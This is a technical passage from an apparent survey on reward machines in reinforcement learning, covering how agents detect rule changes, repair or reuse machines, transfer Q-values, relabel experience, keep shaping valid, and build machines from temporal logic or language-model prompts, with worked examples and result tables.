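MORPHIN used about 1.7 times fewer steps than the baseline, but the baseline was weak because it had almost stopped exploring and had little chance of finding a goal in the opposite corner. MORPHIN took longer to adapt to the second change than to the first, even though the second change brought back the original goal. The paper reports that MORPHIN retained high Q-values for earlier goals, but these results don't show that this made it faster when an old goal returned.

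In the second experiment, a simulated traffic junction, MORPHIN detected an increase in traffic at episode 3,000 and recovered quickly. It failed to detect a decrease at episode 8,000 because the new rewards lay within the range of earlier ones. This did little harm, since lighter traffic improved both agents' results.

Suitable settings also depend on the size of the rewards. The paper's example settings are δ = 0.5, H = 300 and k = 5. If an agent had earned 100 in each of 300 episodes and then started to earn 0, these settings would trigger an alarm at the fourth failure. In the coffee task, where a delivery earns 1, an alarm with the same settings would take more than 600 failures, and an error of 1 would move the learning rate less than 2 per cent of the way towards its maximum.

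Alami and colleagues combine their Bayesian detector with UCRL2, a learner that explores by assuming the best environment consistent with its data. After each detected change, the combined algorithm relies only on recent observations. Its regret over T steps with K changes grows at most in proportion to

D·O·√(A·T·K·log(T/p)) + K·log(K/p) / KL,

where O and A are the numbers of environment states and actions, D measures how long it can take to get from one state to another, and KL belongs to the change that is hardest to detect. With four times as many changes, the first term doubles. The second term is the cost of detection. It grows without limit as the changes get smaller, even though a tiny change may cost the agent very little, so the bound is most informative for abrupt changes. Alami and colleagues report that the algorithm outperformed earlier methods in a variety of synthetic environments.

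These experiments show that change detection can help an agent recover. Neither algorithm has a reward machine, so the experiments don't show how well an agent can repair one.

### Discarding, windows and weights

After an alarm, the agent can discard all its old traces and learn a new machine. This removes every contradiction but also loses rules that still hold. If decorations still end the episode, for example, the robot may have to break another one to relearn that. False alarms also waste time. If relearning takes 150 episodes and the test gives a false alarm every 420 deliveries, the robot spends more than a quarter of its time relearning a rule that never changed. If the agent set the old traces aside instead of deleting them, it could restore them after a false alarm.

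With a *sliding window*, the agent keeps only its last W traces, so outdated ones drop out without the agent having to detect a change. With W = 500, however, old and new deliveries can contradict each other for up to 500 episodes after a change, and an exact learner may find no machine during that time. Rare events may also be missing from the window. If the robot breaks a decoration once in 1,000 episodes, a window of 500 contains no broken decoration about 61 per cent of the time. JIRP would need a further modification to use a window, because it stores only counterexamples. It collects no new ones while its machine is correct, so the window would eventually be empty.

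The agent can also give older traces less weight. Suppose it multiplies all old weights by 0.99 after each delivery and predicts the weighted average reward. After the reward falls from 1 to 0, the prediction drops below 0.5 after 69 deliveries. With a factor of 0.9, this takes only 7 deliveries, but a single misreading moves the prediction by 0.1 instead of 0.01. Weights suit learners that average rewards, such as LRM, or that can leave examples unexplained, such as the Prob-IRM algorithm of Parac and colleagues. They don't help an exact SAT search, which has to fit every trace, however small its weight.

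All these methods require a choice about how fast to forget. Alami and colleagues review several earlier algorithms that restart on a schedule or use a sliding window, some of which need to be told in advance how much the environment will change. A change-point test avoids a fixed schedule, but the agent must choose an alarm threshold instead.

### Keeping one machine for each set of rules

If an old rule might return, the agent can store the old machine. Suppose it has one machine for deliveries to the office and another for deliveries to the guard's desk. When office deliveries start to fail, it can switch to the second machine and go straight to the guard's desk instead of exploring to find the new destination.

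The agent can also use past switches to set a better prior. If the rule has changed about once every 20 deliveries, the prior odds of a change are 1 to 19. One failure raises the odds to even, and a second raises them to 19 to 1. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, the odds after two failures were 0.36 to 1.

The robot may need to run a deliberate test to identify the right machine. Suppose its library also has a machine that requires both coffee and mail at the office. Both this machine and the guard's-desk machine predict no reward for delivering coffee alone to the office, so the robot can't use those failed deliveries to tell them apart. It has to produce a sequence for which they predict different rewards, such as {c}, {g}, where g is the event "at the guard's desk". It also has to consider that none of its machines may be right.

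Ordinary reinforcement learning research has explored similar libraries. Canonaco and colleagues note that the hidden-mode model of Choi and colleagues must be given the number of modes in advance. A later method estimates each mode's rewards and transition probabilities as the mode appears, and an extension of it uses CUSUM to detect switches. *Context Q-learning* keeps a separate table of Q-values for each mode, which protects old knowledge but uses more memory. *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2019) also combines a change-point test with a reinforcement learner, and tests the combination on random MDPs, traffic signals and energy management for sensors.

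### Repairing the old machine

Often only a few entries in the machine's tables are wrong. The move to the guard's desk requires changing two entries in the coffee machine. In the state "coffee in hand", {o} should now earn 0 and leave the machine in that state, while {g} should earn 1 and end the task.

Failed deliveries reveal only the first error. Once that error is repaired, the machine predicts no reward for anything, so the robot has to explore until it happens to carry coffee to the guard's desk. But the repaired machine still describes the decorations correctly, so the robot doesn't have to learn about them again.

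*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* includes a repair step that adjusts only the rewards. This step could handle a reward cut if the agent first discarded the outdated counterexamples, but it can't add a state for mail. A solver could instead search for the machine that fits the recent traces and differs from the old one in as few entries as possible. Xu and colleagues suggest inferring the new machine from the previous one as future work.

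### Using the old machine to choose new queries

Researchers who learn automata from software face a similar problem whenever a program gets a new version. *Adaptive automata learning* uses the model of the old version to learn a model of the new one with fewer queries. The learner uses the old model to choose queries, but the answers come from the new system. An outdated model can therefore lead to wasted queries, but unlike an outdated trace, it doesn't add false answers to the data.

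The old model supplies *access sequences*, which lead to particular states, and *separating sequences*, which prove that two states are different by producing different outputs from them. In the original coffee machine, {c} leads to "coffee in hand", and {o} separates that state from "no coffee" because it earns 1 with coffee and 0 without. If only the rule about decorations has changed, the learner can confirm both states with the queries {o} and {c}, {o}. If the coffee now has to go to the guard's desk, both queries earn nothing at the office, and the learner has to find a new separating sequence, {g}.

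Earlier methods used separating sequences only after the access sequences of the old model. This fails if the robot now has to visit a badge reader before it fetches coffee, because {c} alone no longer leads to "coffee in hand". *State Matching and Multiple References in Adaptive Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2024) addresses this with the AL# algorithm, which matches states of the new system with states of the old model that have given the same outputs so far, however the learner reached them. It can then try {o} after {badge}, {c}. The algorithm also accepts approximate matches, in which two states agree on most inputs.

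Kruger and colleagues changed six models in 14 ways, with 30 random seeds for each, and used AL# to learn the changed versions. The table gives the total number of inputs, in millions, for four types of change. In types 8, 9 and 14, the new system combined the original model with an altered copy. The last column shows the result when AL# had both as references.

| Type of change | No old model | Original model | Original and altered copy |
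|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73.0 | 0.8 | Not tested |
| 8 | 100.1 | 68.1 | 25.7 |
| 9 | 313.9 | 141.1 | 35.3 |
| 14 | 234.9 | 7.2 | 3.2 |

Reuse saved about a third of the inputs in type 8 and about 99 per cent in type 5. Two references were better than one, which supports keeping a library of machines. In type 9, approximate matching misled the learner by pairing states of the altered copy with states of the original. A variant that allowed only exact matches needed 36.8 million inputs instead of 141.1 million. With only the altered copy as a reference, AL# needed 212.1 million inputs for type 14, far more than with the original but fewer than with no model.

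These savings may not carry over to a robot. The 0.8 million inputs for type 5 come to about 4,400 for each system learned, which is manageable for software that accepts any input immediately. A robot may have to cross a building to produce one label, and it can't produce some sequences of labels at all.

The learner also has to determine when to start again. Ferreira and colleagues note that the leading adaptive algorithm of the time had to be notified that the system had changed, while CEAL does not. The notification could come from a change-point test.

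### Direct tests of reward machine learners

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have changed the reward rules without warning while an agent was learning a reward machine, so the predictions above about JIRP, LRM and L* remain untested.

The closest work with reward machines is *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Formulas and Reward Machines* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2021). Their agent learns a series of tasks, extends its reward machine for each new one and transfers what it has learned. It outperformed agents that learned each task from scratch. But the agent receives every task as a logical formula, so it never has to infer from its rewards that the task has changed.

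In automata learning, *Tree-Based Adaptive Model Learning* (2022) comes closer to a direct test by replacing the target automaton with a changed version after 10,000 queries. The paper's algorithm needed 25 to 30 per cent fewer queries to learn the new version than the previous adaptive method did. The algorithm could send any input to the automaton, whereas an agent with a reward machine has to find a policy that produces each label sequence, and it loses reward while it does so.

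## Keeping learned behaviour after the machine is edited

An agent that has repaired its reward machine still has Q-values, stored experience and perhaps shaping potentials from the old one. It can delete them all and learn from scratch, which is safe but slow. Most edits leave part of the task unchanged, so some of what the agent has learned still applies.

### Adding mail to the coffee task

Suppose the robot must now collect mail after fetching coffee and before going to the office. The new machine has three active states: v₀ ("no coffee"), v₁ ("coffee, no mail") and v₂ ("coffee and mail"). The event m ("at the mail room") moves the machine from v₁ to v₂, and reaching the office earns a reward of 1 only in v₂. Stepping on a decoration still ends the episode.

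In this numerical example, the mail room is one step west of the coffee machine, so the corridor's cells from west to east are now the mail room, the coffee machine, cells 1, 2 and 3, and the office. The table compares fully trained Q-values from the old task with the correct values for the new one, at γ = 0.9.

| New state | Copied from | Position | Action | Old Q-value | Correct Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
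| v₂ | u₁ | Mail room | East | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| v₀ | u₀ | Cell 1 | West | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| v₀ | u₀ | Cell 1 | East | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| v₁ | u₁ | Coffee machine | West | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| v₁ | u₁ | Coffee machine | East | 0.73 | 0.48 |

With both items in hand, the robot only has to reach the office, as it did before with coffee, so v₂ can keep the Q-values of u₁ unchanged. The values for v₀ are too high, because the route is now two steps longer, but they still send the robot west to the coffee machine. They are a useful start, though on a map with two coffee machines they could send the robot to the wrong one if the machine nearer the office is farther from the mail.

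Copying u₁ to v₁ is a mistake here because the robot then goes east to the office without mail and earns nothing. If the mail room were in cell 2, the copy would work well, because the robot would pass through the mail room on its way to the office.

Inflated values can also take a long time to disappear. Under the old machine, pushing against the office wall with coffee in hand counts as a delivery, so it has a Q-value of 1. In v₁ the reward for this push is 0, but the learning target is 0.9 times the best value in the same cell, which is still inflated. Each push lowers the estimate by at most a tenth, so reaching the correct value of 0.35 takes at least ten pushes.

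Starting v₁ at zero avoids this but can erase useful values. When the robot first steps from cell 1 to the coffee machine, the target is 0.9 times a value in v₁ that is still 0, so the target is also 0. With a learning rate of 1, the 0.66 drops to 0, and the robot now prefers to go east from cell 1.

### When two machine states are equivalent

Xu and colleagues give an exact condition for copying. A state u of machine A and a state v of machine B are *equivalent* if the two machines, started in u and v, give the same rewards for every possible sequence of labels:

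A[u](λ) = B[v](λ) for every label sequence λ.

There are infinitely many sequences, but a search over pairs of states can check them all:

1. Start with the pair (u, v).
2. For each label, compare the two rewards. If they differ, the states are not equivalent, and the labels that led here prove it.
3. If they agree, find the pair of next states and add it to the list, unless it is already there.
4. Repeat for every pair on the list. If no rewards differ, u and v are equivalent.

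For this check, a terminal state counts as a state that gives 0 for every label. The old machine has four states and the new one has five, including terminal states, so there are at most 20 pairs. Four events give 16 labels, so the check needs at most 320 comparisons.

Starting from (u₁, v₂), both machines give 1 for the office and 0 for everything else, and the only new pairs are (done, done) and (failed, failed), so u₁ and v₂ are equivalent. From (u₀, v₀), all the first rewards are 0, but coffee leads to (u₁, v₁), where the office earns 1 in the old machine and 0 in the new one. The sequence {c}, {o} therefore separates u₀ from v₀.

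Xu and colleagues prove that equivalent states have the same optimal Q-values. With one step left, the expected rewards are equal, because the machine state does not affect how the environment moves. Any label takes two equivalent states to two equivalent states, so if the values are equal with k − 1 steps left, they are also equal with k.

So how much learned behaviour survives depends on where in the task the edit falls. If the robot first has to visit a badge reader and the rest of the task is unchanged, both old active states still have exact equivalents in the new machine. If it has to get a signature after reaching the office, neither state does. Loops also hurt transfer. If the robot has to repeat the coffee task forever, even u₁ and v₂ stop being equivalent, because the next round will require mail too.

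The condition is sometimes stricter than necessary. When the reward for a delivery falls from 1 to 0.5, no active state has an equivalent, although halving every Q-value would be correct. Two states also fail the condition if they differ only on a sequence that the environment can't produce.

### How JIRP carries Q-values over

The basic version of JIRP resets all Q-values whenever it infers a new machine. The improved version compares each new machine state with each old one and copies the Q-values if the two are equivalent. The remaining states get fresh initial values. Xu and colleagues prove that JIRP still converges to an optimal policy with this change.

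They did not measure the benefit of transfer separately. Their experiments combined it with two other improvements and compared the result with different algorithms, not with JIRP without transfer. The closest evidence comes from the TCIRL experiments described earlier, in which carrying Q-values over raised returns early in training but barely changed final returns.

The benefit may be small while the agent is still finding its first good machine. In the earlier JIRP corridor example, the robot revised its machine three times. Checking those machines by hand shows that no active state in any of them is equivalent to one in the machine before it, so JIRP would have copied nothing. The early machines were wrong about the whole task. A small edit to a mature machine, such as the mail requirement, offers a better chance of finding equivalent states.

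### Relabelling old experience

The agent can also retrain on experience it already has by *relabelling* it. This means running the stored labels through the new machine to find the machine states and rewards it would have produced.

Suppose the robot once made the delivery {c}, { }, { }, { }, {o}, with a final reward of 1. The new machine moves to v₁ at the first label, stays there and gives 0 throughout. In another old episode, the robot happened to enter the mail room after picking up coffee. That episode still earns 1, so the robot already has an example of the new task. Relabelling can therefore change an episode's total reward, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of methods that revise rewards during training.

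QRM doesn't need whole episodes, because it can turn any stored step into a counterfactual experience for each state of the new machine. This fixes the zeros in v₁. The agent replays in v₁ any stored step from the coffee machine to the mail room, even one taken without coffee. The target is 0.9 × 0.66 = 0.59, which is already correct because v₂ inherited exact values. Replaying a step from cell 1 to the coffee machine in v₀ then gives 0.9 × 0.59 = 0.53, which is also correct, so the robot doesn't have to move to learn either value.

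The agent also has to recompute whether each step ended the episode. Arriving at the office with coffee used to end it, but in v₁ the robot can still go and fetch the mail.

Relabelling is valid only under certain conditions:

- The stored labels must cover every event that the new machine reads. If the new event is "at the badge reader", the agent has to recompute the labels from the stored environment states, which must contain the necessary information.
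- The environment must still respond to actions as it did when the agent recorded the steps. Old steps through a corridor that is now blocked would teach a route that no longer exists.
- The learning algorithm must be off-policy. PPO, for example, learns from steps that its current policy has just taken, so it can't simply reuse an old store.
- The usual conditions for QRM's counterfactual updates must hold: the new machine is correct, and the environment behaves the same way in every machine state.

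The relabelled rewards are the new machine's predictions, so relabelled traces can train a policy but can't be used as evidence for the machine. After a rule change, an old trace may be useless for inferring the machine because its rewards are out of date, but its individual steps still show how the robot moves through the building.

### Shaping when the potentials change

As explained earlier, potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged because the extra rewards add up to the same constant for every policy. That argument assumes fixed potentials, but an edit to the machine changes them. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, prove that the guarantee survives if the extra reward has the form

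γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time when the agent arrived in s, and t′ is the time when it arrived in s′. On leaving a state, the agent must subtract the same potential that it added on arrival, even if the potential has changed in the meantime.

For the coffee task, value iteration earlier gave potentials of −0.9 for u₀ and −1 for u₁. The same calculation for the new machine gives −0.81 for v₀, −0.9 for v₁ and −1 for v₂. If the edit happens between episodes, each episode uses one set of potentials, and they cancel as usual. If it happens while the robot is carrying coffee, the next step must still use the old potential of −1 for the state the robot leaves, not −0.9.

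Devlin and Kudenko tested the theorem with deliberately unhelpful potentials. A Q-learning agent had to cross a maze whose shortest route took 41 steps. In one version, each state got a new random potential between 0 and 50 every time the agent entered it. In another, the random potentials tended to be higher farther from the goal. The potentials kept changing, but in 100 runs of 1,000 episodes each, the agents learned the 41-step route. They took longer than an agent without shaping, so the guarantee covers the final policy but not the speed of learning.

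Stored Q-values may need a correction too. A shaped Q-value equals the ordinary one minus the potential, so when the agent copies Q-values from u to v, it should add Φ(u) − Φ(v). For u₁ and v₂ the correction is zero, because value iteration always gives equivalent states the same potential. For u₀ and v₀ it is −0.09. If a new state v has no old state to copy from, its Q-values should start at −Φ(v), which matches an ordinary Q-value of 0. For v₁ this starting value is 0.9. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the agent's ability to use the shaping rewards depends on its initial Q-values.

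Replayed experience is riskier. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways to update stored shaping rewards. The agent can recompute both potentials in each step with the current function, which makes the rewards consistent with the ordinary theorem for fixed potentials. Or it can update only the arrival state's potential and keep the old one for the departure state, but then the terms no longer cancel.

The mail task shows how much damage the second method can do. Suppose the robot is at the coffee machine holding coffee, and all the stored steps come from u₁.

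| Method | Value of pacing up and down forever in v₁ | Value of fetching the mail and delivering |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute both potentials | 0.90 | 1.49 |
| Recompute only the arrival potential | 1.90 | 1.59 |

With mismatched potentials, each step of pacing earns 0.19 instead of 0.09, so an agent trained on this data would learn never to deliver anything. The agent can avoid this by storing unshaped rewards and adding the shaping each time it replays a step.

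If the potentials keep changing, the agent has to learn a series of slightly different problems, even when rewards are recomputed consistently. This matters for *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), which cites Devlin and Kudenko's theorem to justify improving a learned potential throughout training. Bahrpeyma argues that the published description doesn't show that the recomputed replay rewards meet the theorem's conditions. If a reward machine changes only occasionally, the agent has time to adjust between edits.

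### A machine that grows with each task

LSRM, a method from Zheng and colleagues, names each machine state after what remains of the task, so it does not have to search for equivalent states. It describes tasks in a temporal logic with an added operator, "then". The agent keeps one large reward machine in memory, with a set of Q-values for each state. When a new task arrives, LSRM works out what would remain of it after each possible label and adds a state only if that remainder is not already in the machine.

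Suppose the first task is "coffee, then office". The machine gets states for the whole task and for its parts, "coffee" and "office". If the second task is "mail, then office", LSRM adds states for "mail, then office" and "mail". The machine already has a state for "office", so LSRM reuses that state's Q-values.

If this agent is now given the task "coffee, then mail, then office", the remaining task once it has coffee is "mail, then office", which it has already learned, so only the starting state is new. The robot in the earlier example had to learn v₁ because it had never delivered mail.

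To find such matches, LSRM compares different ways of writing the same task and picks the one with the fewest unfamiliar parts. Here it would group the task as "coffee, then (mail, then office)", because it has not yet learned "coffee, then mail". It then builds starting Q-values for each new state from those of its parts. Zheng and colleagues tested four rules for doing this and found that the best one depends on the operator:

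- For "A and B", average the Q-values of A and B.
- For "A or B", use the Q-values of whichever part has the higher best value in the current environment state.
- For "A then B", copy the Q-values of A.

The main experiment had six tasks on the office grid and ten on the Minecraft-like grid. The agent learned two tasks per phase, and each phase lasted 30,000 steps on the office grid and 400,000 on the Minecraft-like grid. Zheng and colleagues compared LSRM with two baselines that learned each task from scratch, QRM with shaping and QRM without it, and averaged the results over 20 trials. LSRM completed tasks in fewer steps than both baselines in every phase except the first, when it had nothing to transfer.

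With the worst rule for each operator, LSRM did only slightly worse and still beat QRM without shaping. This suggests that much of the gain came from having some relevant starting values, and less from choosing the best rule.

### First-order machines

Some changes need no edit if the machine describes objects by their properties. In *FORM*, transitions can use first-order logic expressions such as "all yellow checkpoints" and "any blue checkpoint". For the task "visit all yellow checkpoints, then the goal", an ordinary machine needs a state for every subset of checkpoints visited, which means 64 subsets for six checkpoints. A first-order machine needs one state for the whole group. It keeps a list of the checkpoints visited since it entered that state and includes the list in the policy's input.

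FORM trains a separate PPO policy for each machine state and divides the final reward equally among the policies that took part. In QRM, each state's Q-values depend directly on the next state's, so the mail requirement affected v₀ as well as v₁. FORM's policies are less closely linked, so they are easier to reuse separately.

In the transfer experiment, the agent first learned the task with two yellow checkpoints and then moved to grids with four and six. The reward machine stayed the same. Keeping the policy for reaching the goal and retraining only the policy for visiting checkpoints let the agent learn much faster than from scratch on both grids. Retraining both policies, starting from their old versions, gave a moderate gain with four checkpoints and a marginal gain with six. A single policy shared by all machine states did not transfer.

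The experimenters knew in advance which policy to retrain. An agent could work this out by writing the old and new tasks as ordinary machines and running the pair search above on them. The states in which only the goal remains would be equivalent, although the machines would be large if there were many checkpoints.

First-order machines are also faster to infer when they are smaller than the ordinary ones. The table gives the time ILASP took to find the correct machine, with a limit of one hour.

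| Task | Ordinary machine | First-order machine |
|---|---|---|
| All yellow checkpoints, then the goal | 16.3 s | 1.0 s |
| Any green checkpoint except one, then the goal, avoiding lava | 0.6 s | 0.5 s |
| Any blue, all yellow, checkpoint 7, then the goal | Timed out | 12.8 s |

In the second task, the two machines have the same number of states, so there was little to gain.

### Bounds from old Q-values

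When no state has an exact equivalent, old Q-values may still show that some actions can't be optimal. *Reward Adaptation Via Q-Manipulation* (Vora and Zhang, 2025) uses the old values to calculate upper and lower bounds on the new ones. If one action's upper bound is below another's lower bound, the agent can rule out the first action before it starts learning.

The method assumes that the new reward is a known function of one or more old rewards, and that the environment's transition probabilities are unchanged. If the new reward is a sum of old ones, the sum of the old optimal Q-values is an upper bound on the new optimal Q-value. For the lower bound, the agent adds the optimal Q-value for one old reward to the worst possible Q-values for the others. It repeats this for each old reward and keeps the highest total.

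Suppose a robot carrying coffee has learned one policy for delivering to the office 2 steps east and another for delivering to the guard's desk 20 steps west. Under a new rule, either delivery earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The worst possible value is 0, since the robot might never deliver.

| Action | Office Q-value | Guard's desk Q-value | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
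| East | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| West | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Going west can earn at most 0.86 and going east earns at least 0.90, so the robot can rule out west. The algorithm then tightens the bounds by repeated updates similar to value iteration. These updates require a model of which environment states can follow each action.

The method suits edits that change only the reward numbers in a reward machine. After a cut from 1 to 0.5, the upper and lower bounds are both half the old Q-value, so they give the new value exactly. The method doesn't suit adding the mail requirement, because a delivery that used to earn 1 now earns either 0 or 1, depending on whether the robot has mail. The old Q-values are still upper bounds, since every delivery that satisfies the new rule also satisfies the old one, but they don't provide a useful lower bound.

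Vora and Zhang compared their method with ordinary Q-learning and with an earlier transfer method that combines the best parts of old policies. The tests included a racetrack, a frozen lake and randomly generated environments. Averaged over 30 runs, their method learned fastest. When actions had predictable results, the bounds often met at the correct values, so the agent needed no further learning. The advantage shrank as each action had more possible outcomes. For rewards that combine old ones non-linearly, the starting bounds are only approximate, so the agent may rule out an optimal action.

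A later version, *Provably Efficient Reward Transfer in Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Markov Decision Processes*, adds a proof that the method reduces the experience the agent needs if it has an accurate model of which states can follow which. Neither version tests the method on reward machines.

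## Writing and editing machines from formulas, plain language or by hand

The people who change a reward rule usually know the new rule. If they can write it down, the robot doesn't have to work it out from failed deliveries. They can edit the reward machine's table by hand, or write a formula or a sentence in plain language and let a program build the machine.

### Translating a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines events with "and", "or", "not" and operators about time. The coffee task needs two of these operators. F φ means that φ holds now or at some later step, and X φ means that φ holds at the next step. Leaving out decorations, "eventually coffee, and then eventually office" becomes

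F(c ∧ X F o).

Without the X, a single step with the label {c, o} would complete the task.

Camacho and colleagues turn such a formula into a reward machine in two stages. Existing software first translates the formula into a deterministic finite automaton, which accepts or rejects each finite sequence of labels. The second stage attaches a reward to every transition that ends in an accepting state. With a reward of 1, the coffee formula gives this machine:

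| State | Label | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ (no coffee) | without c | q₀ | 0 |
| q₀ (no coffee) | with c | q₁ | 0 |
| q₁ (coffee in hand) | without o | q₁ | 0 |
| q₁ (coffee in hand) | with o | q₂ | 1 |
| q₂ (delivered, accepting) | any | q₂ | 1 |

Once the robot has delivered coffee, the formula in the last row stays true however long the episode continues, so the machine gives a reward of 1 at every later step. With γ = 0.9, one delivery would be worth 10 instead of 1. Camacho and colleagues prevent this by adding a clause that allows the robot, once it has coffee, to be at the office only at the last step of the trace. A trace that continues past the delivery then no longer satisfies the formula. Making q₂ a terminal state also prevents the repeated rewards.

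A person can also write several formulas, each with its own reward. The machine runs all the automata side by side and adds up their rewards, so its number of states can be the product of theirs. Ten automata with three states each give up to 59,049 combined states. A single formula can also produce a huge automaton, because the worst-case size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and 2^(2ⁿ) exceeds 4 billion at n = 5. Camacho and colleagues note that the available tools still work well in practice. The same two stages work for regular expressions and for parts of other specification languages.

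### Rewriting the formula at run time

Building the whole machine in advance is wasteful if the robot will visit only a few of its states. *Formula progression*, a technique from Bacchus and Kabanza, instead rewrites the formula after each label so that it describes only what remains to be done. Zheng and colleagues, whose agent stores Q-values by remaining task, use these rules:

- An event becomes "true" if the label contains it and "false" if not.
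- For "and", "or" and "not", progress each part separately and recombine the results.
- X φ becomes φ.
- F φ becomes "the progressed φ, or F φ".

The last rule is a special case of their rule for "until". Either φ comes true starting from this step, or the robot still has to bring it about later. Here is the coffee formula on a short trace:

| Step | Label | Remaining formula | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
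| Start | | F(c ∧ X F o) | |
| 1 | {o} | F(c ∧ X F o) | 0 |
| 2 | {c} | F o | 0 |
| 3 | { } | F o | 0 |
| 4 | {o} | true | 1 |

At step 2, the rules alone produce F o ∨ F(c ∧ X F o). The second half implies the first, so the program can shorten the formula to F o. Without such simplifications, it may treat two descriptions of the same remaining task as different machine states.

Each distinct remaining formula is a machine state, which the program creates only when the robot reaches it. The task of delivering coffee to ten offices in any order has 1,024 possible remaining formulas, but an episode in which the robot visits the offices one by one produces only 11.

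*LTL2Action* (2021) uses progression to train one policy for many tasks. The agent gets a new formula in every episode, and its policy takes the remaining formula as an input. *Reinforcement Learning of Flexible Policies for Symbolic Instructions with Adjustable Mapping Specifications* (2025) does the same for inspection tasks, such as reading a meter and then checking a valve for rust. With such a policy, a user can change the task by replacing the formula, without rebuilding a machine.

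*Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) points out that this approach is limited to tasks that a finite trace can complete, because the agent receives its reward when the formula becomes "true". "Always avoid decorations" progresses to itself after every safe step and never becomes "true", so a robot that obeys it forever receives no reward.

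### Tracking every part of a formula

Progression discards the parts of the task that are already done, but *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (Brindise, Langbort and Ornik, 2026) keeps them. Its algorithm splits a formula into a tree and marks every part as true, false or open at each time step. "Open" means that the algorithm can't yet determine whether the part is true or false.

Suppose the robot must fetch coffee and mail in any order, written F c ∧ F m. The tree has five parts: the whole formula, F c, F m, c and m. If the robot reaches the coffee machine at its third step, F c becomes true, while F m and the whole formula remain open. The event c has the history false, false, true, which the algorithm compresses to false, true. The compressed histories of all five parts form a signature of the robot's behaviour. A robot that fetches the mail first has a different signature, even though it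 ends up with the same items.

The extra detail requires more computation. The number of calculations is at most proportional to 2^L × T², where L is the height of the tree and T is the number of steps. For this tree, which has a height of 2, the formula gives 40,000 for 100 steps and 4 million for 1,000. Brindise and colleagues also show how to use the tracking record as the state of a reward machine, but such a machine would have far too many states for QRM to keep a separate Q-table for each.

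One machine proposed by Brindise and colleagues rewards the agent only when it produces a tracking state for the first time. This could help an agent whose policy keeps it away from counterexamples, by giving it a reason to try the same events in a different order. They present the method as theory and have not yet tested it on a learning agent.

### ARM-FM: a machine from a prompt

Few people can write temporal logic. Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, let them describe the task in plain language:

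1. A person supplies a description of the task and an image of the environment.
2. A language model drafts a reward machine, and a second model criticises the draft. They repeat this for several rounds. A person can take over the critic's role in any round.
3. The result has three parts: the machine itself, Python code that detects each event, and an instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up the blue key".
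4. Another model converts each instruction into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar instructions have similar numbers. The policy receives the embedding of the current machine state along with the environment state.
5. The agent trains on the sum of the environment's own reward and the machine's reward.

The embeddings let the agent share what it learns between machine states. For example, an agent that can pick up a blue key can reuse some of what it learned when a new machine requires a red one.

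GPT-4o wrote the machines for the first three environments below, and smaller open models wrote 1,000 machines for the fourth. Results are averages over three runs.

| Environment | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid: keys, doors and blocked rooms | The same learner without a machine, with or without a curiosity bonus; a language model acting directly | Near-perfect reward on the three hardest tasks, where the others made no progress |
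| Craftium: mine a diamond in a Minecraft-like world | The same learner without a machine | Finished the whole sequence of wood, stone, iron and diamond; the other made minimal progress |
| Meta-World: a simulated robot arm | The same learner, rewarded only for success | Higher success rates on most tasks |
| XLand-MiniGrid: up to ten tasks at once | Versions without the machine's rewards, the embeddings or both | Only the full version kept performing well with ten tasks |

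The machines rewarded intermediate steps, such as finding a key, and the agents without a machine got no such rewards. The first three comparisons therefore show that the generated rewards were useful, but not whether a handwritten machine would have been better.

In a test of *zero-shot* generalisation (solving a new task without further training), the agent trained on two tasks and then received a reward machine for a third. It solved the third task, which combined steps similar to ones it had practised. The test covered only one combined task in a familiar environment, so it provides little evidence of how often the method would work.

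People corrected some of the machines:

| Environment | Problem | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, unlock a door and pick up an object | No transition for dropping the key | A person asked for one |
| MiniGrid, find a key in a corridor of rooms | Too few intermediate rewards | A person suggested rewards for crossing doors or entering new rooms |
| Meta-World, all tasks | The arm settled for partial success, such as grasping an object without moving it | A person rescaled the rewards |

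The other machines needed no correction. However, another language model judged whether the 1,000 XLand machines were correct. Larger models wrote correct machines more often, and some were better at writing the machine than at writing the code for its events.

The Meta-World correction is a revision based on experience, but a person had to make it because the training algorithm has no step for changing the machine.

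### Learning to detect the events

ARM-FM's detectors are programs that read the simulator's internal data, which a real robot doesn't have. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) instead learns its detectors from a limited set of labelled recordings. It also trains two value functions for each event, one estimating how close the agent is to making the event true and the other how close it is to making it false.

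The agent combines these estimates to measure its progress on any machine that uses the same events. For "A and B" it takes the lower of the two values, and for "A or B" the higher. It then estimates the value of being in environment state s and machine state u as

V(s, u) ≈ max [ V_φ(s) × (r + γ v(u′)) ],

where the maximum is over the transitions out of u. Here φ is the condition on a transition, V_φ(s) is the estimated closeness to meeting it, r is its reward and v(u′) is a rough value for the next machine state. Suppose a robot without coffee has a closeness of 0.7 to the coffee machine. With γ = 0.9 and v("coffee in hand") = 1, its value is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The agent uses these values as shaping potentials.

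The robot experiment used 350 recordings of a simulated arm with two drawers and three boxes. No recording involved more than one box. The table gives average returns over five runs.

| Task | Best recording | With full shaping | With shaping from the machine state alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the red box as long as possible | 736 | 1,538 | 0 |
| Pick up the red, blue and green boxes in order | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
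| Reveal the green box if it is in a closed drawer, then lift it | 1 | 0.61 | 0 |

The arm learned to pick up all three boxes in order without a demonstration of that sequence. Reward shaping based only on the machine state, in the style of Camacho and colleagues, failed because an arm that moves at random almost never lifts a box, so the machine almost never changes state.

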